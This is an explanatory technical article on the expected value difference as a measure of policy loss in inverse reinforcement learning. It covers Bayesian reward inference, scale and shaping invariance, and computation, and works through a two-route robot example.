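# Expected value difference as a measure of policy loss when the reward is uncertain

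## How can a policy be judged when nobody has written down the reward?

In reinforcement learning, the expected value difference (EVD) measures how far a policy falls short of the best one available. It is the highest value that any policy achieves under a given reward function, minus the value of the policy in question under the same function. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with agents that act step by step and collect numerical rewards. In the textbook problem, the reward function is known, so a policy can be judged by calculating its value.

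For many tasks, nobody has a reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, speed, a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. A reward function would have to give each of these a weight. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither believed they could write down those weights with any confidence. Showing somebody how to drive is much easier. Much of the research that uses EVD starts from that situation, where there are some demonstrations, the reward behind them is unknown, and somebody needs to know how good a policy is.

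### Markov decision processes and value

The standard model of an agent and its environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the agent is in a *state* s and picks an *action* a. A *transition function* T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A reward function R assigns a number to each state. (Some authors assign it to a state and action together, or to a whole transition; within one fixed environment the choice makes little difference.) The model also includes a distribution over starting states and a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps counts for about 0.35.

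A *policy*, written π, is a rule giving the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. An agent that follows π passes through a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and the *return* of that sequence is the discounted sum R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … Chance enters through the transitions and sometimes through the policy itself, so the return differs from run to run. Two functions record its average:

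V^π(s) = the expected return from state s when the agent follows π

Q^π(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V^π(s′), with the sum running over next states s′

Unlike V, the Q-function gives the expected return when the agent takes action a now, whether or not π would have chosen it, and follows π from then on. The value of a policy as a whole, written V^π with no state, is the average of V^π(s) over the starting states.

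An *optimal policy* achieves the highest possible value in every state. Every finite MDP has at least one. The value functions of an optimal policy, V* and Q*, satisfy V*(s) = maxₐ Q*(s, a). In each state, the policy takes an action with the highest Q*-value. Changing the reward function R in the same environment changes these values and may change the optimal policy.

### Rewards built from features

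A reward function over ten thousand states is ten thousand separate numbers. To reduce this, researchers commonly describe each state by a short list of features φ(s) and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w·φ(s). In the driving case, one feature might equal 1 when the car has just hit another and 0 otherwise, and a second might mark the middle lane. The only unknowns are then the weights w. The assumption is less restrictive than it looks because the features may themselves be non-linear functions of the state, as Brown and Niekum (2017) note in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It fails when the features leave out something that affects the reward, since no choice of w can then reproduce the true reward.

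Linearity also makes values much easier to compute. Abbeel and Ng derive the result in a few steps:

V^π = E[Σ γᵗ R(s_t)] = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(s_t)] = w · E[Σ γᵗ φ(s_t)] = w·μ(π)

The weights come out of the expectation because they are the same at every step and in every run. The remaining factor, μ(π), is the vector of *feature counts*, the expected discounted amount of each feature that the policy encounters. It depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward. After computing μ(π) once, we can find the policy's value under any candidate weights with one multiplication and one addition per feature, which saves a lot of computation when there are hundreds of candidates.

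A small example makes this concrete. A robot stands in a start cell that has no features. It can take a short route to a goal through one gravel cell, or a long route through two paved cells. At the goal it stays for ever and receives reward 0. There are two features, paved and gravel, and γ = 0.9. The robot is in the start cell at time 0, so on the short route it reaches the gravel at time 1, and the gravel count is 0.9. On the long route it crosses paving at times 1 and 2, for a paved count of 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. In the order (paved, gravel), then,

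μ(short) = (0, 0.9) and μ(long) = (1.71, 0).

The robot has one real decision, in the start cell. Whether gravel is worse than paving, and by how much, nobody has told it.

### Inferring the reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) looks for a reward function that explains observed behaviour, rather than using given rewards to find good behaviour as reinforcement learning does. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early success in which researchers recorded an expert helicopter operator's flights, inferred the operator's preferences over 24 features, and used the resulting reward to train a remotely controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

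Inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult because behaviour nearly always fits more than one. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the full set of rewards that fit a given policy. A policy is optimal under a reward R exactly when the action it takes in each state has a Q-value at least as high as any other action's. For a fixed policy, Q-values are linear in the rewards, so each comparison is a linear inequality, and the rewards that satisfy all of them generally fill a region of the reward space. That region always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under that reward.

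Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to it in every state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Brown and Niekum fix the reward's scale by requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1, which also excludes the all-zero reward.

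Fixing the units does not remove all the ambiguity. Suppose that both kinds of terrain carry a penalty, p for paving and g for gravel, with p + g = 1. The short route is worth −0.9g and the long route −1.71p, so the short route is optimal whenever p is at least about 0.345. A demonstrator who always takes the short route might dislike gravel nearly twice as much as paving, or might not mind gravel at all. If the demonstrator never errs, further demonstrations of the same choice cannot distinguish these cases. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch make the general point that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Amin and Singh propose watching the same agent in several environments, and they prove that a small number suffices if the learner may choose the transition dynamics freely. A learner with a fixed set of recordings cannot choose the dynamics.

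A demonstrator who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. Perfect behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much, while the frequency of errors helps indicate the size of the difference. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this. If the demonstrator errs in a particular, known way (the softmax rule described below), the demonstrator's exact action probabilities are enough to determine how the true reward ranks all policies in that environment. Knowing only the optimal actions is not enough, except in trivially small environments, because two rewards can agree on the best policy and still rank the others differently. This is a serious problem when judging a policy that is not the best.

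### Putting probabilities on rewards

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), gave up the search for a single answer and spread probability over the candidate rewards instead. Their method has two inputs besides the environment. One is a *prior* P(R), the probability of each reward before any demonstration. A uniform prior suits a learner with no opinion; a prior that peaks at zero suits a task in which most states hardly matter. The other input is a *likelihood* P(D | R), the probability that the demonstrator would have produced the demonstrations D if R were the true reward. Bayes' theorem combines them into the *posterior over rewards*:

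P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R)

For the likelihood, Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise return and keeps to one policy throughout. The demonstrator picks better actions more often, according to the *softmax* or Boltzmann rule:

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, b)), with the sum running over all actions b

The likelihood of a set of demonstrations is the product of these terms, one for each recorded state and action. β measures how reliable the demonstrator is assumed to be. At β = 0, the rule makes every action equally likely, so demonstrations carry no information. As β grows, the rule approaches perfect optimality. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) treats β as known rather than estimating it, and describes this as the usual practice in the field.

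With more than a handful of candidate rewards, the posterior has no convenient formula, so in practice researchers draw *samples* from it. Each sample is a reward picked at random, with each candidate's chance of being picked equal to its posterior probability. If 30% of the rewards in a large batch of samples have some property, the posterior probability of that property is roughly 30%.

Ramachandran and Amir produce the samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the space of rewards. Each step picks a neighbouring reward at random. If the neighbour has a higher posterior probability than the current reward, the walk moves there. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the neighbour's posterior probability divided by the current reward's, and stays put the rest of the time. In the long run the walk spends time at each reward in proportion to its posterior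 probability. Because the method uses only ratios of probabilities, nobody has to compute the constant that makes them sum to 1. The likelihood takes the most computation, because each new reward has its own Q*, and finding Q* means solving the MDP again. Ramachandran and Amir reduce this work by keeping the old optimal policy and updating it only when the new reward makes some other action better.

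Even so, MCMC scales badly to large problems. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the repeated solving by placing the uncertainty directly on Q*. The reward can then be recovered from Q* in one step, by subtracting from each Q-value the discounted value expected at the next state. Their method approximates the posterior rather than drawing true samples from it, but it can learn from raw pixels, which they report as a first for Bayesian IRL.

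Any posterior depends on the assumptions behind its likelihood, so the posterior probabilities here are conditional on the softmax rule being about right. This calls for caution, because Skalse and Abate regard it as practically impossible for a simple rule to capture how human preferences produce behaviour. They find that the standard rules tolerate some kinds of error, but that a mild mistake about the demonstrator's discount factor or the transition function can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

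### Three candidate rewards for the two routes

For simplicity, the robot considers only three candidate rewards, each with weights whose absolute values sum to 1. Under A, the weights for (paved, gravel) are (−0.6, −0.4), so paving is somewhat worse than gravel. Under B, they are (−0.3, −0.7), so gravel is worse. Under C, they are (−0.05, −0.95), so gravel accounts for nearly all of the penalty. Multiplying the weights by the feature counts gives the value of each route. For example, under A the short route is worth −0.4 × 0.9 = −0.36 and the long route is worth −0.6 × 1.71 = −1.026.

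| Candidate reward | Weights (paved, gravel) | Value of short route | Value of long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.6, −0.4) | −0.36 | −1.026 |
| B | (−0.3, −0.7) | −0.63 | −0.513 |
| C | (−0.05, −0.95) | −0.855 | −0.0855 |

The short route is optimal under A, and the long route is optimal under B and C. All the values are negative because the robot can only lose reward on the way to the goal, and reaching the goal gives no reward.

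These values are also the Q*-values of the two actions in the start cell, so the softmax rule can use them directly. With β = 1, a demonstrator would take the short route with probability 0.66 if A were the true reward, 0.47 if B were, and 0.32 if C were. The other cells offer only one action, so they don't affect the likelihood. Suppose the three candidates have equal prior probabilities and the robot sees a demonstrator take the short route twice. Squaring the three likelihoods and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives posterior probabilities of about 0.58 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.13 for C, which the example rounds to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

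The posterior depends heavily on the trust parameter, β. With β = 10, a single demonstration of the short route would raise the probability of A to about 0.81 and reduce that of C to below 0.001. At the lower level of trust, a robot that samples from the rounded posterior will draw C about one time in ten.

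## What exactly is the expected value difference?

The robot has to pick a route before anyone tells it which of the three candidate rewards is true. Suppose it copies the demonstrator and takes the short route, and C is the true reward. The short route is then worth −0.855, while the long route would have been worth −0.0855. The robot loses the difference, 0.7695, which is the expected value difference of the short route under C.

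For any policy π and any reward R, the definition is

EVD(π, R) = V*_R − V^π_R

V*_R is the optimal value under R, and V^π_R is the value of the evaluated policy, both averaged over the starting states. The same subtraction works for one state at a time:

EVD(π, R, s) = V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s)

Averaging the second quantity over the starting states gives the first, because a single optimal policy is best from every state. Brown and Niekum define EVD this way and place no restriction on where π comes from. An engineer may have tuned it by hand, or an agent may have learned it on a different task with a known reward.

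EVD is never negative, since no policy can be worth more than the best one. It is zero when the policy takes only actions with the highest Q*-value in every state it can reach from a starting state. More than one policy can meet this condition if some actions tie. Mistakes in states the policy never reaches don't affect EVD. For example, a driving policy that would fail on ice can have an EVD of zero in a city where it never freezes, although the single-state version would still show the fault if evaluated at an icy state. EVD therefore depends on the distribution of starting states as well as on the policy and the reward.

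For the two routes, and for a policy that tosses a fair coin between them, the losses are as follows.

| Evaluated policy | EVD under A | EVD under B | EVD under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0 | 0.117 | 0.7695 |
| Long route | 0.666 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.333 | 0.0585 | 0.38475 |

No row is all zeros, so no route is optimal under all three rewards. The short route is the wrong choice under both B and C, so counting wrong actions would give the two cases the same score, even though the loss is more than six times as large under C.

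### What "expected" averages over

The word "expected" refers to an average over where the agent starts, how the environment responds, and any randomness in the policy, but not over uncertainty about the reward. The entry 0.117 is calculated assuming that B is the true reward, so it does not depend on how probable B is. Getting a single number for the short route requires a separate step to combine the three entries in its row, such as averaging them.

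Because EVD first averages the return under each reward, a rare disaster may have no effect on it. Suppose the gravel hides a ditch, the robot falls into it once in every thousand runs, and each fall reduces the return by 100. Under A, the value of the short route drops by 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, from −0.36 to −0.46. This is still higher than the long route's −1.026, so the short route remains optimal and its EVD is 0.

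Each loss is already an average over runs, so no method of combining losses across candidate rewards can recover the information about individual falls into the ditch, even if it uses only the worst candidates. To give a fall more weight, the designer has to change the reward or replace the average return with a more cautious measure. For instance, if the penalty for a fall were 1,000, the short route would be worth −1.36, the long route would be optimal, and the short route would have an EVD of 0.334.

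### Policy loss, inverse learning error and regret

Ramachandran and Amir used the same gap in 2007 under the name *policy loss*. They calculated V*(s) − V^π(s) for every state and combined the results with a p-norm, which measures the size of a vector. With p = 1 the norm is the sum of the gaps, and as p grows it approaches the largest single gap. This version has no distribution of starting states, so a state the agent would hardly ever visit counts as much as one it passes through in every run. In their experiments, they generated random environments with between 10 and 1,000 states and reported the p = 1 loss of the learned policy under the true reward. Their Bayesian method had a substantially lower loss than Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm. The comparison is fair between environments of the same size, but comparing losses across sizes needs more care because the sum grows with the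 number of states even if the average gap stays the same.

*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) uses "expected value difference" as the name of a score. Brown and Niekum adopted the name and treat the 2007 and 2011 measures as the same metric.

In their survey, Arora and Doshi use the term *inverse learning error* for a norm of V^{π_E} − V^{π̂_E}, where π_E is the expert's policy, π̂_E is the learned one, and both values are computed under the true reward. They compare values because two simpler measures have problems. Comparing the learned reward with the true one, number by number, is unhelpful because quite different rewards can share an optimal policy. Counting the states where the learned policy differs from the expert's can also mislead, since a single wrong action in a crucial state may ruin the task and yet barely change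 the count.

Inverse learning error is the same as Ramachandran and Amir's policy loss if the expert is optimal. Otherwise the two differ, and inverse learning error even counts a learner's improvement on the expert as error, because a norm ignores the sign of the difference in value.

In decision theory, *regret* is the gap between the best available result and the one obtained. EVD is the regret of a policy under a stated reward.

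### Scoring algorithms when the experimenter knows the reward

Levine and colleagues used EVD to evaluate inverse reinforcement learning algorithms. They wanted to show that their algorithm, GPIRL, could learn rewards that are not weighted sums of the given features. One of their test environments was *objectworld*, a 32 × 32 grid with coloured objects placed at random. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and each action has a 30% chance of moving it in a different random direction. Every object has an inner and an outer colour. The true reward is positive in cells that are both within three cells of an object with outer colour 1 and within two cells of an object with outer colour 2. It is negative in all other cells within three cells of an object with outer colour 1, and zero elsewhere. Inner colours and any other outer colours are distractors.

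The algorithms received the features, such as the distance to the nearest object of each colour, and between 4 and 128 example paths of eight steps each from a demonstrator that made random errors. To score an algorithm, Levine and colleagues found the best deterministic policy for the learned reward and calculated its value under the true reward. They then subtracted this from the value of the true policy. The score therefore depends on the true reward, which the algorithms never received.

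They also tested each learned reward in four new grids with the objects rearranged, called transfer environments. (A poster by Levine and colleagues for the same work mentions ten.) They repeated every test eight times with different random environments. With 16 or more examples, GPIRL consistently learned rewards that performed as well as the true one, and it continued to do so as the number of distractor colours rose. MaxEnt and FIRL improved with more examples but did worse than GPIRL throughout. MaxEnt, a widely used method, was limited here to weighted sums of features, while FIRL builds its own features but assumes an optimal demonstrator.

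The results were less lopsided on a simulated highway, where the task was to drive as fast as possible without exceeding twice the speed of traffic near a police vehicle. With discrete features, GPIRL was only modestly better than the other methods on the training roads but much better on new ones. The other methods had learned rewards that produced reasonable driving on the training roads but did not depend on the right features. A low EVD in one environment is therefore weak evidence that EVD will be low in another. GPIRL's advantage was also larger because Levine and colleagues picked tasks that are hard for linear methods. They expected MaxEnt to do about as well when features that make the reward linear are already known.

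In the highway tests with human demonstrators, the reference policy is, according to the poster, the *stochastic* policy under the true reward. Such a policy sometimes takes inferior actions, so its value is below the optimum, and a very good learner could in principle score below zero. Under the definition at the start of this section, this score is the gap to a particular policy, not an EVD.

Outside a test bed, the true reward isn't available to put into the formula. Brown and Niekum's method draws candidate rewards from the posterior and calculates the evaluated policy's EVD under each one. The formula is unchanged, but the result is a list of losses, each of which would be correct if its candidate were the true reward. A low score in this list therefore means that the policy would be good under that candidate, whereas in the grid experiment it meant that the policy was good.

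### Gaps that are easily confused with EVD

Much of the literature on learning from demonstrations measures a policy against the demonstrator. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard guarantee for apprenticeship learning, the approach that Abbeel and Ng introduced. If a policy's feature counts lie within a distance ε of the expert's, and the weight vector has length at most 1, the policy's value lies within ε of the expert's value, whatever the weights are. To get from there to EVD, we have to add the demonstrator's own shortfall:

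V*_R − V^π_R = (V*_R − V^demo_R) + (V^demo_R − V^π_R)

The apprenticeship guarantee includes only the second bracket. Suppose C is the true reward and the demonstrator takes the short route by mistake. If the robot copies the demonstrator, its gap to the demonstrator is 0, but its EVD is 0.7695. If it takes the long route instead, the gap is −0.7695 and its EVD is 0. The gap to the demonstrator equals EVD only when the demonstrator is optimal.

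Another common quantity keeps the policy fixed and changes the reward. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the difference between a policy's value under a learned reward and its value under the true one. In the example, the short route is worth −0.36 under A and −0.63 under B, a difference of 0.27. This is the error in forecasting the short route's value from A when B is true, not how much better the robot could have done under B, which is 0.117. The forecasting error can be large even when the EVD is zero, because a wrong reward can shift the values of all policies by the same amount and leave the best policy unchanged.

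In work on learning by trial and error, "regret" usually means a running total. If the learner follows policy π₁ in the first episode, π₂ in the second and so on, its accumulated regret after K episodes is EVD(π₁, R) + … + EVD(π_K, R). A robot that tried the long route 100 times under A before settling on the short one would have accumulated a regret of 66.6, but its final policy would have an EVD of 0. Accumulated regret is useful when mistakes during training do real damage, while the final policy's EVD is more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy it.

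### Changes to the reward that leave EVD alone

EVD is a difference between two values, so anything that raises both equally cancels. For example, adding a constant k to the reward in every state raises the value of every policy, including the optimal one, by k + γk + γ²k + … = k/(1 − γ), which is 10k when γ = 0.9. The EVD therefore stays the same.

A less obvious change also cancels. Designers often add small extra rewards to guide a learner, such as a bonus for getting closer to the goal. *Potential-based shaping* does this with a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state. A step from s to s′ earns an additional γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over the first T steps of a run, the extra rewards add up to

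Σ γᵗ [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. As T grows, γᵀ shrinks to nothing and only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends on where the run started and not on what the agent did. Every policy's value at s therefore changes from V^π(s) to V^π(s) − Φ(s), a result that an MIT (2022) course sets as an exercise. V*(s) changes by the same amount, so EVD stays the same in every state.

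Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping of this kind preserves the optimal policies. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves the stronger result that EVD depends on, that such shaping doesn't change the difference in value between any two policies. Its proof adds the potential back to the Q-function of the shaped reward instead of working through the long sum. The resulting function satisfies the original reward's Bellman equation, which relates each Q-value to the Q-values one step later. That equation has only one solution, so the function must be the original Q-function.

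This matters for inference because a learner may recover a shaped version of the true reward without knowing it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that every reward that solves its relaxed form of the inference problem gives the same value differences between policies as the true reward, as long as the transition function and the discount factor stay fixed. The learner can therefore use any of these rewards to compare policies in one environment, but it needs the exact reward if the transition function or the discount factor changes.

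Two rewards can have the same optimal policies but give different EVDs. Rewards B and C both make the long route optimal, yet the short route loses 0.117 under B and 0.7695 under C. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) group rewards both by whether a given data source can distinguish them and by whether they give the same answer to a chosen calculation. The data are sufficient for that calculation if rewards the data cannot distinguish always give the same answer. In the two-route example, observing an optimal demonstrator cannot distinguish B from C, so the observations are enough to choose a route but not to calculate how much the other route would lose.

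### When an episode ends at the goal

The argument about constants depends on the agent receiving the constant in every state forever, but many tasks end. Skalse and colleagues represent a terminal state as one that the agent never leaves, where the reward is always 0. If a designer adds a constant to the reward in every state except the terminal one, the agent receives it a different number of times under policies that finish at different times.

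The robot spends two time steps outside the goal on the short route and three on the long one. Adding a constant k to the reward for each of these steps therefore adds k(1 + 0.9) = 1.9k to the value of the short route and k(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 2.71k to that of the long route. Under A, the short route's value then exceeds the long route's by 0.666 − 0.81k instead of 0.666. With a time penalty of k = −0.1, the difference grows to 0.747, which is the EVD of the long route. With k = 1, the robot collects more reward by arriving later, so the long route becomes optimal and the short route has an EVD of 0.144. If the robot also received k at every step after reaching the goal, both routes would gain 10k and the EVDs would be the same as without the constant.

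Shaping needs the same care. When an episode stops on reaching the goal at time T, the term γᵀΦ(goal) does not vanish, and it depends on how quickly the policy reached the goal. Setting Φ(goal) = 0 removes this term. The per-step constant k is a special case of shaping, with potential −k/(1 − γ) in every state, and it fails in tasks that end because that potential is not zero at the goal.

### The unit of reward

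Multiplying a reward by a positive number c leaves the optimal policies unchanged but multiplies every value, and therefore the EVD, by c. Brown and Niekum point out that the loss therefore can't be bounded from above unless the reward's scale is fixed, because a suitable c can turn any positive loss into any other positive loss. They fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1, written ‖w‖₁ = 1.

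Requiring ‖w‖₁ = 1 also limits how large EVD can be. If π* is an optimal policy, the loss is w·(μ(π*) − μ(π)), which cannot exceed the largest difference in any single feature count. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, each count is at most 1/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.9 the loss is at most 10.

Other authors fix ‖w‖₂, the square root of the sum of squared weights, at 1. The two rules set different units. They agree when a reward puts all its weight on one feature, but when the weight is spread over several, ‖w‖₂ is smaller than ‖w‖₁, so fixing ‖w‖₂ scales the reward up. Reward A, at (−0.6, −0.4), has a ‖w‖₂ of about 0.72, and dividing by this raises the loss of the long route from 0.666 to 0.924.

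Under both rules, the loss still depends on how the features are measured. Suppose the gravel feature equals 10 in a gravel cell instead of 1, perhaps because an engineer recorded the length of gravel in decimetres rather than metres. The gravel weight must then be a tenth of what it was to express the same preferences. Reward C becomes (−0.05, −0.095). The absolute values of these weights sum to 0.145, so rescaling them to sum to 1 multiplies every loss under C by about 6.9. The table gives the three non-zero losses of the two routes under each convention.

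| Loss | ‖w‖₁ = 1 | ‖w‖₂ = 1 | ‖w‖₁ = 1, gravel feature × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route under A | 0.666 | 0.924 | 1.041 |
| Short route under B | 0.117 | 0.154 | 0.316 |
| Short route under C | 0.770 | 0.809 | 5.307 |

The preferences and the best route are the same in each row. The rows differ in how a loss under one candidate compares with a loss under another, and this can affect a decision. Suppose the robot picks the route whose largest possible loss is smaller. With ‖w‖₁ = 1 it takes the long route, since 0.666 is less than 0.770. With ‖w‖₂ = 1 it takes the short route, since 0.809 is less than 0.924. With the rescaled gravel feature it takes the long route again, by a wide margin.

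The scale also affects the posterior. In the softmax rule, β multiplies the Q-values, so doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling β. Under A with β = 1, the demonstrator takes the short route with probability 0.66 if ‖w‖₁ = 1 and 0.72 if ‖w‖₂ = 1. Arora and Doshi cite a proof by Neu and Szepesvári that the accuracy of inverse reinforcement learning is closely tied to the scaling of the features.

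A raw EVD of 0.1 is hard to interpret without the norm and the units of the features. Dividing each EVD by the EVD of a uniformly random policy under the same reward partly fixes this, because it cancels the scale.

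## How is it computed from value functions?

Calculating EVD requires the optimal value and the value of the evaluated policy, both under the same reward. Solving linear equations gives the evaluated policy's value. Calculating the optimal value requires finding the best policy, which may differ between candidate rewards when the true reward is unknown. Calculating the optimal value takes most of the computing time and introduces many of the errors.

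### One candidate reward

With a known transition function and a manageable number of states, *value iteration* finds the optimal values. It starts from any guess, such as zero everywhere, and repeatedly updates every state by the rule

V(s) ← R(s) + γ maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

Each pass over the states, or sweep, multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge to V*. Under reward C, where a paved cell gives −0.05 and the gravel cell gives −0.95, the values change as follows.

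| Sweep | Start | First paved cell | Second paved cell | Gravel cell | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.95 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.045 | −0.095 | −0.05 | −0.95 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.0855 | −0.095 | −0.05 | −0.95 | 0 |

A fourth sweep changes nothing, so V*(start) = −0.0855. The start cell needs three sweeps because each sweep passes values back one step.

Evaluating a policy is simpler because its own actions replace the maximum. The values satisfy V^π = R + γP^πV^π, where the matrix P^π holds the transition probabilities under π. This is one linear equation per state. For the short route, we can solve them backwards from the goal:

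V(goal) = 0 + 0.9 × V(goal), so V(goal) = 0

V(gravel) = −0.95 + 0.9 × 0 = −0.95

V(start) = 0 + 0.9 × (−0.95) = −0.855

The difference is −0.0855 − (−0.855) = 0.7695, as before. The last step is to average over starting states, which doesn't change the result here because the robot always begins in the start cell. If half of its runs began on the gravel, the EVD would be 0.38475, because every policy goes straight to the goal from there and the difference is zero.

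*Policy iteration* is another way to find the optimal value. It evaluates a policy exactly, switches each state to the action with the highest Q-value, and repeats until no action changes. If it starts from the policy whose EVD is being computed, the first round gives V^π and the last gives V*, so the EVD is the total improvement over all rounds. If it starts from the short route under C, the first round gives the long route a Q-value of −0.0855 in the start cell, against −0.855 for the short one. The policy switches to the long route, and the second round changes no actions.

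Normalising the result requires evaluating one more policy, the uniformly random one, which here is a coin toss. The coin toss loses 0.38475 under reward C. The short route loses twice as much, so its normalised EVD is 2.

### Many candidate rewards

The general solution of the linear equations is V^π = (I − γP^π)⁻¹R. Ramachandran and Amir use this form to show that a fixed policy's value is a linear function of the reward. Each entry of the inverse matrix is the expected discounted number of visits to one state when starting from another, which does not depend on the reward. Weighting each state's features by these visits and summing over states gives the feature counts μ(π).

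The evaluated policy therefore needs only one evaluation, however many candidate rewards there are. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* that, with N candidates, k features and |S| states, separate evaluations take on the order of N|S|³ operations, while a shared one takes on the order of |S|³ + Nk.

The optimal value has no equivalent shortcut because it is the largest w·μ(π) over all policies, and the policy that achieves it can change with w. In the robot's case, we could compute the feature counts of both routes and pick the better route for each w. But there are too many policies to enumerate in the 9 × 9 grids from Brown and Niekum's experiments, which have four actions per cell and therefore 4⁸¹ (about 6 × 10⁴⁸) deterministic policies.

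Planning once for the average reward does not work either. The average of A and C has weights (−0.325, −0.675), and its optimal value is about −0.556. The optimal values under A and C average about −0.223, which is higher because each is computed using the best route for its own reward, while planning for the average reward allows only one route for both.

Brown and Niekum name this repeated planning as one of the main drawbacks of their method. Ramachandran and Amir reuse the last reward's optimal policy, which is called a *warm start*. If that policy is no longer optimal, a few steps of policy iteration are usually enough to find one that is. In the two-route example, the best route changes only when paving's share of the penalty crosses about 0.345, so no replanning is needed while a random walk through the rewards stays on one side of that value.

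Bayesian IRL already does much of the planning needed for the EVD, because its softmax likelihood uses Q*. The optimal value of a state is its largest Q*-value, so the Q-values from the likelihood calculation also supply the optimal term of the EVD, as Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) point out in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the program stores the optimal value with each sampled reward, evaluating another policy requires one set of feature counts, plus a multiplication and a subtraction per sample.

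This works only if the robot will operate in the environment where it saw the demonstrations. In a building with a different layout, the stored Q-values are wrong, and each candidate needs a new plan.

### Which actions cause the loss?

Subtracting two values gives the size of the loss but does not show which decisions caused it. An identity from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, breaks the total down by action. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and then behaves optimally. It loses V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which we can call the *action loss*. This is zero for a best action and positive for any other. The EVD is the expected discounted sum of the action losses along the evaluated policy's own path:

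EVD(π, R) = E[Σ γᵗ (V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t))]

To derive it, replace Q*(s_t, a_t) with R(s_t) plus γ times the expected value of V*(s_{t+1}). The right-hand side becomes

E[Σ γᵗV*(s_t) − Σ γᵗ⁺¹V*(s_{t+1})] − E[Σ γᵗR(s_t)]

In the first bracket, every term after V*(s₀) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. This leaves the average of V*(s₀), which is the optimal value. The last expectation is V^π. The same cancellation occurs in potential-based shaping with V* as the potential.

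Kakade and Langford prove a more general version for the difference in value between any two policies. They call Q − V the *advantage* of an action and multiply all values by 1 − γ. The version above follows from comparing the evaluated policy with an optimal one and reversing the sign.

For the short route under C, the only action loss is in the start cell. It is −0.0855 − (−0.855) = 0.7695, with a discount of 1 because it occurs at time 0. There is no choice of action in the gravel cell or at the goal, so the loss there is zero and the total matches the result of the subtraction. The coin toss takes the short route half the time, so its EVD is half as large.

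A later mistake adds less to the EVD because it is discounted more. If the robot had to cross five featureless cells before reaching the start cell, the same wrong turn would come at time 5 and add 0.9⁵ × 0.7695, or about 0.454. Small mistakes can also add up. A policy that loses 0.01 at every step forever has an EVD of 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 with γ = 0.9 and 1 with γ = 0.99. An engineer can use this breakdown to tell whether a policy's loss comes from a mistake in a single state or slight faults everywhere.

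The identity also holds with the two policies' roles swapped, using the states that an optimal policy visits and the evaluated policy's own Q-values. Kakade and Langford use this version to explain why a policy can be far from optimal even when no single change of action would help much in the states it usually visits. There may still be large gains in states that an optimal policy visits often and this one rarely reaches. Their bound on the loss therefore includes the largest ratio between how often the two policies visit any one state.

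### An imperfect benchmark

In a large problem, the planner may return a policy b that is good but not optimal. Using b as the benchmark gives

V^b − V^π = EVD(π, R) − EVD(b, R)

so the computed loss is too small by exactly the benchmark's own EVD. Suppose that under C the planner returns the coin toss. The short route then appears to lose 0.38475, half of its true loss, and the long route appears to lose −0.38475. With exact values, a negative result proves that the benchmark is not optimal. A positive one proves only that the benchmark is better than the evaluated policy. Taking the best policy anyone has found as the benchmark removes the negative numbers, but a loss of zero may then just mean that nobody has found anything better.

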